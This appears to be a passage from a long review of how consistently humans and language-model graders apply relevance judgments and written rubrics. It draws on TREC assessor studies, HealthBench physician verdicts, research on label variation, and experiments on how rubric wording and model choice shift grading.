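The two assessors gave the same verdict on 91.2 percent of documents, mostly because both judged nearly all of them irrelevant. Chance agreement at these rejection rates is 84.3 percent, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.44. When the original assessor called a document relevant, the second agreed only about half the time.

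Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems by their average scores, using different combinations of the assessors' judgments, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs of systems that change order / all pairs of systems)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly reversed rankings have a tau of −1. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide about the experiment, gives an average of 0.938. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so only about 16 pairs changed order. Voorhees repeated the test with 74 systems and a set of judgments from the University of Waterloo. Overlap was again about a third, and the ranking stayed mostly the same.

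Language models can also replace the assessors without changing the ranking much. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) compared human and automatic judgments for 77 sets of search results from 19 teams, and the resulting rankings correlated highly. The human assessors were stricter, and giving them the model's help did not appear to improve the correlation.

### When rankings hold and when they fail

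An unusually strict assessor lowers every system's score on a request without changing their ranking. More idiosyncratic judgments may help different systems on different requests, so they tend to cancel out over 49 requests. Both explanations hold only if the disagreements don't consistently favour particular systems.

The simulations in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* show that a large error affecting all systems equally can do less harm to a ranking than a small one that favours some of them. In one version, the researchers randomly reversed the original verdicts on each request at the rate at which a second assessor had actually disagreed. The systems' scores fell to half or less of what they should have been, but the simulated ranking still matched the ranking under the real second assessor with a tau of 0.919. In another version, the chance of a reversal depended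 on how highly the systems had placed the document, as it does in real data. The scores were much more accurate, but tau fell to 0.867. The researchers' explanation is that similar systems tend to return the same documents, so a change of verdict moves all of them together.

Averaging over requests also hides much of the effect of changing judges. Saracevic describes an experiment by Robert Burgin with 100 requests and four sets of judgments. The overall results barely differed between the sets, but the results for many individual requests did. Rubric-based training is closer to the individual request, because it compares responses to one prompt at a time. In another experiment, with only seven requests and two search methods that performed about equally well, changing the judges changed which method ranked higher. Voorhees herself later found that the systems best at finding highly relevant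 documents were not the ones best at finding relevant documents in general.

It also matters whether assessors err towards strictness or leniency. In simulations by Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff, lenient assessors disrupted the ranking, while strict ones left it stable. This is probably because so few documents are relevant. If 8 in 100 are, an assessor who wrongly accepts 5 percent of the rest adds almost 5 false positives. The weakest grader that Mahmoud and colleagues tested also erred almost entirely towards leniency.

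*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment with modern search systems. Eight academics, two per query, rejudged results for 43 short queries on a four-point scale. Agreement was lower than in the older studies, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.17 and 0.28 across the groups of queries, but the average tau was still 0.88 to 0.90.

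The exceptions were mostly systems that used large language models or learned from their outputs. Some of these lost several places under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one set of judgments have fitted systems to one person's idea of relevance. Under the official judgments, the best systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rankings based on the new assessors' averaged grades scored 0.81. They argue that a system scoring much above 0.81 may only have learned the official assessors' preferences.

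### Matching by meaning

Search engineers have made more progress with mismatched words than with disagreement about relevance. Susan Dumais, one of the four psychologists behind the Bell naming studies, helped develop latent semantic indexing, which infers from a collection of texts which words are related. A small example from Dumais in *Information Retrieval* uses the titles of nine technical memos, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory. A word-matching search for "human computer interaction" finds three of the five relevant titles. It misses "The EPS user interface management system" and "Relation of user-perceived response time to error measurement", which contain none of the three words.

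Latent semantic indexing starts with a table X that has a row for each word, a column for each document, and the number of times the word occurs in each cell. A technique called singular value decomposition then approximates the table as a product of three smaller ones:

X ≈ T × S × D′

T gives each word's position on a small number of dimensions, D gives each document's position, and S gives the weight of each dimension. The method keeps only the dimensions with the largest weights, which preserves broad patterns of word use and discards much of the variation in individual word choice. In the example, "human" and "user" never occur in the same title, but both occur with "interface", "system" and "EPS", so the method places them close together. It places the query among the documents in the same way and ranks the documents by the angle between their positions and the query's. With two dimensions,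 it retrieves all five relevant titles and none of the others.

In *Improving the retrieval of information from external sources*, Dumais (1991) found that latent semantic indexing did about 20 percent better than word matching on average across five test collections, with gains ranging from zero to 30 percent. The collections had only 82 to 1,460 documents, and Blair and Maron had warned that methods that work on small collections often do worse on large ones. The method also needs the right number of dimensions. With too few, it merges things that differ, and with too many, it goes back to matching words. Letting users mark relevant results and then searching again improved performance by as much as 67 percent, so feedback from the person who made the request may help more than a better guess at synonyms.

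Modern search systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network calculates so that words or passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In tests by Parry and colleagues, BM25, a standard word-matching formula, put 49 percent of the relevant passages in its first 100 results. Systems that retrieved passages by comparing embeddings and then reordered them with a language model reached 67 percent. Language-model graders have the same advantage over STAIRS, because they can also match different words with similar meanings.

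But the system still has to identify what the user wants. In the same study, two new assessors interpreted the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" differently (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister, while the other imagined a medical reader who needed only the specific types, and rejected nearly everything. Kappa among these two and the original assessor was 0.06. It was 0.08 for "is cdg airport in main paris", even though both new assessors wanted distances or travel times in a perfect answer. They disagreed about weaker answers, such as passages that said only that the airport was near Paris.

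Parry and colleagues also gave assessors written descriptions of what the user wanted for three queries. The descriptions reduced ambiguity, but assessors still interpreted them differently. The researchers concluded that the wording of the query itself was the largest source of disagreement. People who know the subject seem to agree more often. In a 1967 experiment that Saracevic describes, people judged whether 16 documents were relevant to a diabetes research project. Agreement was 40 to 44 percent among medical librarians and 56 to 58 percent among medical experts.

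## Experts applying the same written criterion

HealthBench offers far more data on how experts apply written criteria than the 1967 experiment does, because OpenAI had physicians both write the criteria and grade responses independently.

### How physicians wrote and graded HealthBench

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, describes how OpenAI built HealthBench with physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. A language model pipeline generated most of the conversations from physicians' lists, and physicians then wrote criteria for each conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of these criteria. One gives 7 points to a response that says antibiotics do not treat viral infections. The other takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

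Physicians who wrote criteria for the same conversation sometimes contradicted each other. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and found a rubric that both awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for it.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. They cover critical behaviours such as referring emergencies, and several physicians validated each one. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, describes them as having "strong physician agreement". But physicians who agree that a behaviour matters can still disagree about whether a particular response shows it.

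OpenAI also had 186 of the physicians judge whether responses met the consensus criteria, and published their 60,896 verdicts. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a response and a criterion. At least two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), OpenAI reported agreement of 55 to 75 percent both among physicians and between physicians and its model grader, GPT-4.1. Those figures probably aren't percentage agreement, since physicians were unanimous on 77.5 percent of cases. OpenAI's main measure is macro F1. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", it doubles the number of times both graders gave that verdict and divides by the two graders' combined count of that verdict. It then averages the two results. Physicians marked 77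 percent of criteria as met, so a grader that always said "met" would match 77 percent of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians' agreement with one another. When two graders pass the same share of responses, macro F1 is halfway between kappa and 1. In that case, 0.681 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, which is only "fair" agreement even on the looser scale from medicine.

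GPT-4.1's slightly higher score doesn't show that it grades better than a physician, because a grader that consistently follows the most common reading will match individual physicians more often than a physician with unusual views does. Other models match physicians less well. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, compared five graders with 6,853 of the physicians' verdicts, and GPT-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. On cases where the physicians agreed with one another, GPT-5 matched them 71.8 percent of the time, while always answering "met" would have matched them 85.2 percent of the time. But GPT-5 caught 81.9 percent of the failures that physicians saw, all of which the constant answer would miss. Mahmoud and colleagues found GPT-5 very close to a panel of other leading models on medical prompts, so strong models may share a stricter reading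 than physicians have.

### Where the disagreement comes from

OpenAI's researchers blamed the disagreement on ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and differences among the physicians, such as how much risk they tolerate. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure these causes. They treated each verdict as a number, 1 for met and 0 for not met, and modelled it as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

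The physician effect is large if some physicians give passing grades much more often than others, and the criterion effect is large if some criteria are much easier to meet than others. The residual is the variation that neither effect explains.

| Source | Variance in verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

These variances correspond to standard deviations of about 7 percentage points for the pass rates of physicians and about 17 for those of criteria. So differences in physicians' strictness explain little of the variation. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also did not seem to agree more within their own specialty, but the researchers had to guess specialties from the conversations each physician had graded,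 so they could easily have missed an effect.

They compare the residual with two kinds of noise that Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors describe in the book *Noise*. Pattern noise occurs when people react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise occurs when the same person judges the same case differently at different times.

However, the residual also includes agreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the quality of the response. When two physicians both fail a bad answer on an easy criterion, their verdicts add to the residual. The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of this contribution. Two physicians who graded the same case differed with a probability of about 0.22. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half that probability, or 0.11, which is 61 percent of the total variance of 0.1807. At least 20 of the residual's 81.8 percentage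 points therefore come from differences between responses that both physicians noticed.

A second model predicted whether physicians would disagree on a case. Which of the 34 criteria they were applying explained 3.6 to 3.9 percent of the variance, depending on how the researchers measured disagreement. In a version designed for yes-or-no outcomes, it explained 6.9 percent. The criterion helps predict whether a response will pass, but it is much less useful for predicting whether physicians will disagree about it.

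Most other predictors of disagreement were also weak. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict splits from embeddings of the full text and did no better than chance. Word counts and similar features did only slightly better. Physicians disagreed more often about middling responses than about very good or very bad ones, as Labov's experiment with cups and bowls would suggest. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a case that every physician passed can't also be a split, but a weaker version remained when the researchers left each case's own verdicts out of the measure of quality.

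The clearest result concerns the users' prompts. Physicians had separately labelled 711 of them by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the user's message raised the odds that physicians would disagree by a factor of 2.55. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may imagine a baby and another a ten-year-old, so they may want different answers. The same thing happened with the dysarthria query. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a response should admit it.

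A weakness of this comparison is that the reported analysis doesn't adjust for the criterion. Physicians may have applied different criteria to prompts with missing information, such as whether the response asked for that information, and those criteria may be harder to judge.

### Does the wording matter?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise the ceiling on agreement. The 3.6 to 6.9 percent figure doesn't support the stronger conclusion that wording hardly matters.

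Suppose each of the 34 criteria contained one vague word, such as "appropriate", that divided physicians on 22.5 percent of cases, and that everyone agreed on the rest. Vague words would then cause all of the disagreement. But because every criterion would have the same rate of disagreement, criterion identity would explain none of the variance, and all of it would be in the residual. The analysis measures how much criteria differ from one another, so it misses any problem they share. It also can't distinguish a word that divides readers only on certain responses from a difficulty in the responses themselves.

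The differences between criteria aren't negligible either. When an outcome happens 22.7 percent of the time, as splits do in the model, its variance is about 0.175. The criteria's 3.9 percent share of that is 0.0068, and the square root of 0.0068 is 0.083. A criterion's rate of disagreement therefore typically differs from the average by about 8 percentage points. Physicians would split on roughly 14 percent of cases under a fairly clear criterion and 31 percent under a fairly contentious one. The share of variance is small mainly because individual splits are hard to predict. Some of the gap may come from the subject matter, since the criteria apply to different kinds of conversation.

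Evaluative wording also explains little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models label the requirements in each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Experts disagreed more often on criteria with more normative requirements, and an increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the odds of a split by about 22 percent. Yet a model that combined the measure with the lengths of the criterion and the response had a pseudo R-squared of 1.2 percent, so it predicted splits barely better than giving every case the same odds.

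An effect can matter even when its pseudo R-squared is low. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing had a pseudo R-squared of only 3.4 percent, although the rate of disagreement more than doubled when they were present. A regression that compared the 34 criteria with one another, instead of predicting individual cases, explained 19 percent of the variation in disagreement rates. That estimate is shaky because there are so few criteria, and the simple correlation between normative wording and disagreement, 0.31, could be due to chance. The measure of normative wording was also noisy. One model labeled 91 percent of the requirements normative and another labeled 71 percent, so the word "normative" was itself interpreted differently.

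In the paper's limitations, the researchers report that the criterion's share of the variance fell by half when they allowed each physician to have a personal way of reading each criterion. This would happen if, for example, Rao consistently read "appropriately cautious" more generously than Lind but was no more lenient on other criteria.

The 34 validated criteria were also chosen with unusual care. Hisada and colleagues tested criteria written for single conversations, after revising them for Japan. Two physicians reviewed each criterion and, in the same session, independently graded a response against it. Both approved 93.6 percent of the criteria without changes, but they agreed on only 75.6 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. So two experts may both approve a criterion and still apply it differently.

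Evidence from model graders also points to wording. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports that a panel of five models found 16 percent of its medical criteria contentious. An independent expert had already flagged the most contentious ones as under-specified. One didn't state the time window for switching a patient to a narrower antibiotic, and another didn't state which era's heart failure treatment applied. The models were consistent when they regraded the same material, so the disagreement wasn't simply random.

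None of this proves that clearer wording would have made HealthBench's physicians agree. Testing that would mean having physicians grade the same responses under the original and reworded versions of a criterion, which nobody did in the HealthBench data. The nearest comparison in the Japanese study used a model grader. Its verdicts changed 7.3 percent of the time when it graded again, 10.7 percent when a new translation changed only the phrasing, and 25.5 percent when the criterion had been adapted to Japanese medicine. Changing what a criterion requires had a much larger effect than rephrasing it.

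### Essays, research reports and financial models

A small Korean study shows how much agreement can vary within a single rubric. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature gave to 30 essays, six by students and 24 by language models. The graders, who are experts only in a loose sense, used 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. They had helped write the rubric after discussing an earlier set of essays.

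Park and Han measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability. It was 0.605 for one reader's total score, but only 0.091 for natural Korean phrasing and 0.158 and 0.185 for the two creativity criteria, low enough that there may have been no real agreement. On phrasing, one reader gave every language model a higher average than the students, and another gave every model a lower one. If these scores were used as rewards, the two readers would push a model's phrasing in opposite directions.

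The total looked more reliable partly because the gap between students and models was so large. All three readers gave the models higher totals, by 18 points on average. Spelling and related conventions accounted for almost 5 of those points. The spelling criterion had an explicit threshold, full marks for errors in under 1 percent of words, and every reader gave every model essay full marks on it. The criterion for phrasing offered only "appropriate" for 5 points and "inappropriate" for 0. Phrasing may also be harder to judge than spelling, so the low agreement wasn't necessarily caused by the word "appropriate". With three readers and 30 essays, the exact figures are uncertain. But the study shows that people can write a rubric together and still read parts of it differently, so the conceptual pacts that Brennan and Clark describe evidently don't form for every word.

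Experts can also agree very well. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports in professional fields, ten annotators with PhD-level expertise judged whether reports met, partly met or failed their criteria. Two annotators independently labelled each of 3,695 pairs of report and criterion, with a kappa of 0.841, far above HealthBench's 0.36. *DRBench Pro* focuses on knowledge, and checking whether a report covers a particular point is probably easier than judging whether a response suits a worried patient.

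*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems carry out tasks such as building financial models, supports this explanation. Its graders' scores had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the lead expert. Consistent strictness or leniency doesn't lower a correlation, so this figure somewhat overstates their agreement. The remaining disagreements were mostly about whether a financial model was "verifiable, maintainable, and reliable", and rarely about whether its numbers were correct.

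### Error or information

Researchers who train models on human labels have long argued about what such disagreement means, and whether developers should try to remove it depends on the answer. Traditionally, researchers have treated disagreement as error, so they collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote, or discard the items on which people disagree. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites a 2009 paper by Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman as an example of work that mainly treats disagreement as noise.

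Aroyo and Welty (2015) criticized this approach in *Truth Is a Lie*. They had people read sentences from medical texts and choose the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence said that patients given gadolinium agents, which are used in medical scans, showed signs of a disease. Some people chose "side effect" and others "cause". The two relations had different definitions, but even experts couldn't tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty argue that such disagreement is useful because it reveals a vague sentence or a badly drawn distinction.

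They also argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Annotators therefore had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital, even though the sentence described her as having come somewhere else to get away from it.

In these data, the experts agreed with one another on only 30 percent of the sentences. Across all relations, their accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the crowd. The experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true, even when the sentence didn't express them. Physicians who grade a chatbot might similarly credit a response for information they filled in themselves.

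*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes a more moderate case. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, and keeps "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank argues that "disagreement" wrongly implies that only one side can be right. Majority voting keeps only one answer, and discarding disputed items wastes data and can make the trained model worse. Plank recommends publishing every annotator's labels, as OpenAI did for HealthBench's consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas needed those labels for their analysis.

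Some disagreement is still error, and Plank agrees that distinguishing it from genuine variation is an important and neglected problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which people disagreed on over 30 percent of examples. Pure error accounted for a nontrivial share of those disagreements, but less than a quarter. Aroyo and Welty also support their claim about guidelines with examples rather than a measurement, and a badly chosen rule doesn't show that all rules are harmful.

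Rubrics give this side a further argument, because a criterion has an author who meant something by it, and a grader can get that meaning wrong. Whether a response recommended a double dose of warfarin doesn't depend on the grader's perspective, although Aroyo and Welty hold that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". The argument is weaker for a criterion like "appropriately cautious", since the author may never have decided what it should cover.

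Defenders of variation can answer that agreement isn't always sincere. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation in *The Consensus Trap* and argue that working conditions produce some of the agreement among annotators. Crowdworkers who risk losing pay for unusual answers learn to give the answer they think the client wants. A high kappa may then measure how well people guess what others expect.

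*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to combine the two views. Its statistical model assumes that each annotator has a personal view of the correct label but expresses it with some inconsistency. Applying this model to HealthBench would require physicians to grade the same cases twice. If Lind failed answer A both times, the verdict would reflect a stable reading, and if Lind changed the verdict, at least part of the disagreement with Rao would be noise. No physician in the HealthBench data graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If physicians are anywhere near as inconsistent when they grade chatbots, much of the apparent difference in interpretation could be chance.

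HealthBench also has too few graders per case for either approach to work well. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1 percent of the cases, so most disagreements have no majority to follow. Aroyo and Welty found that they needed about 15 people per sentence before the spread of answers stabilised, so two verdicts are weak evidence of how physicians in general would divide. A developer could give half credit when the two physicians disagree, which is reasonable if both readings are legitimate. But if one physician has misread the criterion, half credit partly rewards a failure or penalises a success, and the developer can't tell from the two verdicts alone which situation applies.

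## Controlled changes to who writes a rubric and how it is worded

Language models make it easy to run the kind of controlled test that the HealthBench data lack. A researcher can have one model write five rubrics for the same task or grade the same essays under several versions of one rubric.

### Different rubrics for the same task

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, come close to measuring variation in rubric writing on its own. They trained agents (language models that can use tools such as web search) and gave each task its own rubric. Programs checked nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent had called a required tool. A model judged only whether the agent had refused the request. So if two rubrics gave the same behaviour different scores, the criteria were almost always the reason.

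GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 each wrote a rubric for each of 200 tasks. People then revised GPT-5.1's rubrics to correct criteria that were ambiguous, too permissive or inconsistent. An agent attempted each task eight times, and the programs scored every attempt under each of the task's rubrics, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the average gap between two rubrics' scores for the same task. For the last row, GPT-5.1 wrote five rubrics for each task.

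| Rubrics compared | Benign tasks | Sensitive tasks | Harmful tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and the human revision | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and the human revision | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3.5 and the human revision | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.136 |
| Two rubrics by GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.120 |

A gap of 0.12 here equals 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale of the headache example. The gaps were smallest for harmful tasks, probably because a rubric for a harmful request mostly requires a refusal, so its author has few choices to make. They were generally largest for sensitive tasks, where the risk is ambiguous.

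GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from one another about as much as they differed from the human revision. But the human revisers started from GPT-5.1's text, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they would have written from scratch. Their version was generally stricter, whereas the differences among GPT-5.1's own rubrics largely cancelled out, and the average score over all 200 tasks stayed between 0.088 and 0.121 in the five rounds.

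Loye and colleagues averaged the scores of the eight attempts before comparing rubrics, so the gaps don't show how much the choice of rubric would affect training. A gap that is the same for every attempt would make no difference to GRPO, and two rubrics with the same average score could still rank the attempts in opposite orders.

Two other experiments in the paper do measure effects on trained models. In one, the researchers trained three models with weights that a language model had chosen for each task, and again with fixed weights. Safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points out of 100, and scores for ordinary tool use by at most 1 point. In the other, they left out one group of criteria at a time. Omitting the criteria on the safety of the agent's final response lowered the safety score from 84.1 to 72.1. Omitting those on what the agent typed into its tools raised the safety score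 by 6.2 points but worsened ordinary tool use by 3.8.

These appear to be single training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. Still, leaving out a group of criteria mattered much more than changing the weights.

Models vary much less than people in the words they choose. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, took 180 reasoning questions and compared two rubrics generated separately for each. They looked only at the names of the rubrics' dimensions, such as clarity or numerical correctness, and calculated a distance:

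distance = 1 − (words found in both rubrics / words found in either)

The average distance was 0.09, so the two sets of names shared about nine words in ten. When the model also saw an answer before writing the rubric, rubrics for different answers to the same question had a distance of 0.37.

By the standards of the Bell experiments, 0.09 indicates very high consistency. But the figure comes from comparing repeated attempts to generate a rubric for one question, and the method groups dimensions under three fixed headings, which guarantees some repetition. Du and colleagues also did not compare the text of the criteria, which can differ a lot even when the names are identical.

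In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o turn a rubric for summaries into a checklist three times. Each checklist had 20 items under the headings of coherence, accuracy and coverage, and GPT-4o labelled each item with the kind of evidence a grader would need to cite. The reported average and spread imply that all 20 items in one checklist called for a short quotation from a single sentence, while only 7 and 8 did in the other two. Showing that a summary is coherent by quoting one sentence is a rather different task from showing it by citing a whole paragraph.

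None of these comparisons had two people write rubrics independently, so they can't show how much a whole rubric by Rao would differ from one by Lind. The contradictory HealthBench criteria about stopping a medication show that people can disagree outright, but one example doesn't show how often they do.

### Rewording the same criterion

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the phrasing of a rubric's criteria affects a grader's scores. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, grade school essays, essays by learners of English, summaries, and sentences generated from structured data. It used each rubric in its original form, in reverse order, and paraphrased. The researchers compared the results with human scores using a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size.

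The paper reports the results in a chart and a written description. Methods that gave the grader the rubric directly tended to show larger shifts in agreement when the order or wording changed. The shifts were smaller for the sentences generated from data, which had the simplest rubric. RULERS, the paper's own method, was fairly stable. It turns the rubric into a fixed checklist once, makes the grader cite evidence, and then adjusts the scores to fit 200 human-scored examples. That adjustment probably explains part of the stability, because it can correct for a grader that has become stricter or more lenient overall.

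The test could miss some effects of rewording, because a paraphrase might raise some scores and lower others without changing overall agreement with people. It could also find effects that are not faults. In the researchers' example of a paraphrase, an explanation that is "completely logical" becomes writing with "flawless reasoning", which a careful reader might well consider a higher standard. If so, a grader would be correct to give different scores.

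Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes to the grading instructions. One version replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms, another added typing errors, and a third added line breaks. They did not rewrite whole sentences because they consider that a new measuring instrument. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, graded summaries, conversations, general responses and images under the original instructions and all three altered versions.

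Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of a response from the behaviour of the grader under each version of the instructions:

probability of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

In this formula, θ is the quality of the response, βₖ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the grader distinguishes responses near that point. After fitting the model, the researchers calculated, for each version of the instructions, how much θ varied among responses that had received the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their average and considered a ratio below 0.1 acceptable.

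On the four criteria for summaries, only 11 of the 28 combinations of grader and criterion had a ratio of 0.1 or less. For fluency, the ratio was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. The larger of two Qwen3 models was steadier on all four criteria for summaries, but on only three of the ten for conversations and general responses, so the researchers' table doesn't support their conclusion that larger models are consistently steadier on text. More detailed instructions usually helped.

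These ratios combine the effects of synonyms, typing errors and line breaks, so they can't isolate the effect of synonyms. They also measure how precise the scores are, not whether the scores change. If a synonym made a grader lower every score by one point, the same responses would still share a score, so the ratio would stay the same.

The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench provides more direct evidence on rephrasing. A new translation changed only 3 or 4 more verdicts per 100 than grading again did.

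### Wording compared with the choice of model and scoring method

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) compared the effect of wording with that of other choices developers make when setting up a grader. The data were transcripts of interviews with 189 adults who had filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores each of eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen. Lin had 11 open models fill in the questionnaire from the transcripts, using five wordings of the instructions and several answer formats and scoring rules. The input was either the whole conversation or only the participant's side. These choices produced 880 different graders.

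On average, two randomly chosen graders disagreed 44 percent of the time about whether a person screened positive, compared with 50 percent for two coin flips. Many of the 880 graders were bad, but excluding the worst only reduced disagreement to 40 percent. The 540 that remained gave a higher score to someone with a positive screen than to someone without one at least 70 percent of the time. Disagreement fell to 12 percent only among the 75 graders that also classified at least 70 percent of the people in each group correctly.

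Lin then compared graders that differed in just one choice. The table gives the median share of people whose result changed. In the last column, each grader had to select the same number of people, taking those it scored highest.

| Choice that differed | Positive or negative screen changed | Selection changed, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 35% | 25% |
| Rating the total directly instead of adding up eight symptoms | 24% | 15% |
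| Counting symptoms that nobody mentioned as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Reversing the answer letters, so that A means "nearly every day" | 20% | 21% |
| Asking for an experienced psychiatrist's judgment | 7% | 8% |

Of the five wordings, only the psychiatrist one changed the phrasing and left the task essentially the same, and it had the smallest effect. Three others changed the grading rule. One was the instruction about unmentioned symptoms, another asked the model to answer as the participant would, and the third asked it to use indirect clues such as tone. Most of the 44 percent therefore comes from the choice of model, the scoring method and the grading rule, although the percentages in the table overlap and can't be summed. Even running a compressed copy of one model in different software changed 21 percent of results, three times as many as the psychiatrist wording.

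The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variance in the total scores, which graders reached by adding up symptoms, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5 percent. Another 15.8 percent arose because answer formats affected some models differently from others.

Much of the disagreement was about how many people to flag. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people almost equally well, but Qwen would flag 24 out of 100 people and Mistral would flag 80. Among the 540 better graders, differences in the number flagged accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. When graders had to flag equal numbers, they disagreed on 18 percent of people.

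If the grader returns a numerical score, the 18 percent figure is more relevant to training, because GRPO ignores leniency that affects every response equally. Leniency does matter with pass-or-fail verdicts, because a grader that passes nearly everything gives most responses to a prompt the same reward, and the model learns little from them. The effect of reversing the answer letters is more worrying than its place in the table suggests, since the letters have no clinical meaning and reversing them still changed the selection in about a fifth of cases, even with equal numbers.

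Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews and again found 40 percent disagreement among the better graders. But the largest model had only 21 billion parameters, and none of the models reasoned in writing before answering. The larger models ranked people better, and their different set-ups agreed more often, though the set-ups still varied considerably in how many people they flagged.

### Criteria that change while the verdict stays the same

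A grader can also be too insensitive to what a criterion says. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses by Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of a criterion. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the same response under both versions. It changed its verdict in 16.8 percent of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2 percent for Llama's.

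The researchers count every unchanged verdict as a failure, but some may be correct. In the headache example, Lind's criterion was "tells the user to seek urgent care for fever, a stiff neck or confusion". Its opposite might be "tells the user not to seek urgent care" for those symptoms. Answer A mentioned none of them, so it should fail both criteria. Only a strict negation, such as "does not tell the user to seek urgent care", would require the verdict to change. If Mistral-7B often wrote opposites of the first kind, even a perfect grader would have scored well below 100 percent.

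A second experiment avoids this problem by reversing the response and keeping the criterion. Mistral-7B wrote one response intended to meet a HealthBench criterion and one intended to violate it. The grader gave both expected verdicts for only 37.7 percent of the 493 pairs. The researchers checked the responses by hand but acknowledge that some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Both Mistral-7B and the grader have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, and medical criteria are hard for models of that size. Even so, the low score suggests that the grader often failed to apply the criterion.

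Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdict from the criterion alone, without the response, and it did better than chance. They suspect that graders take cues from the wording of a rubric. This is weaker evidence than the reversals, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The criterion also helped to predict physicians' verdicts in HealthBench, but that doesn't mean the physicians ignored the responses.

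Tests that use only paraphrases can't detect this fault, because a grader that passed every response regardless of the criterion would give the same verdicts after any rewording. A useful test needs both rewordings that should leave the verdict unchanged and changes of meaning that should alter it. The Japanese study included both.

### Renumbered scales and the graders of 2026

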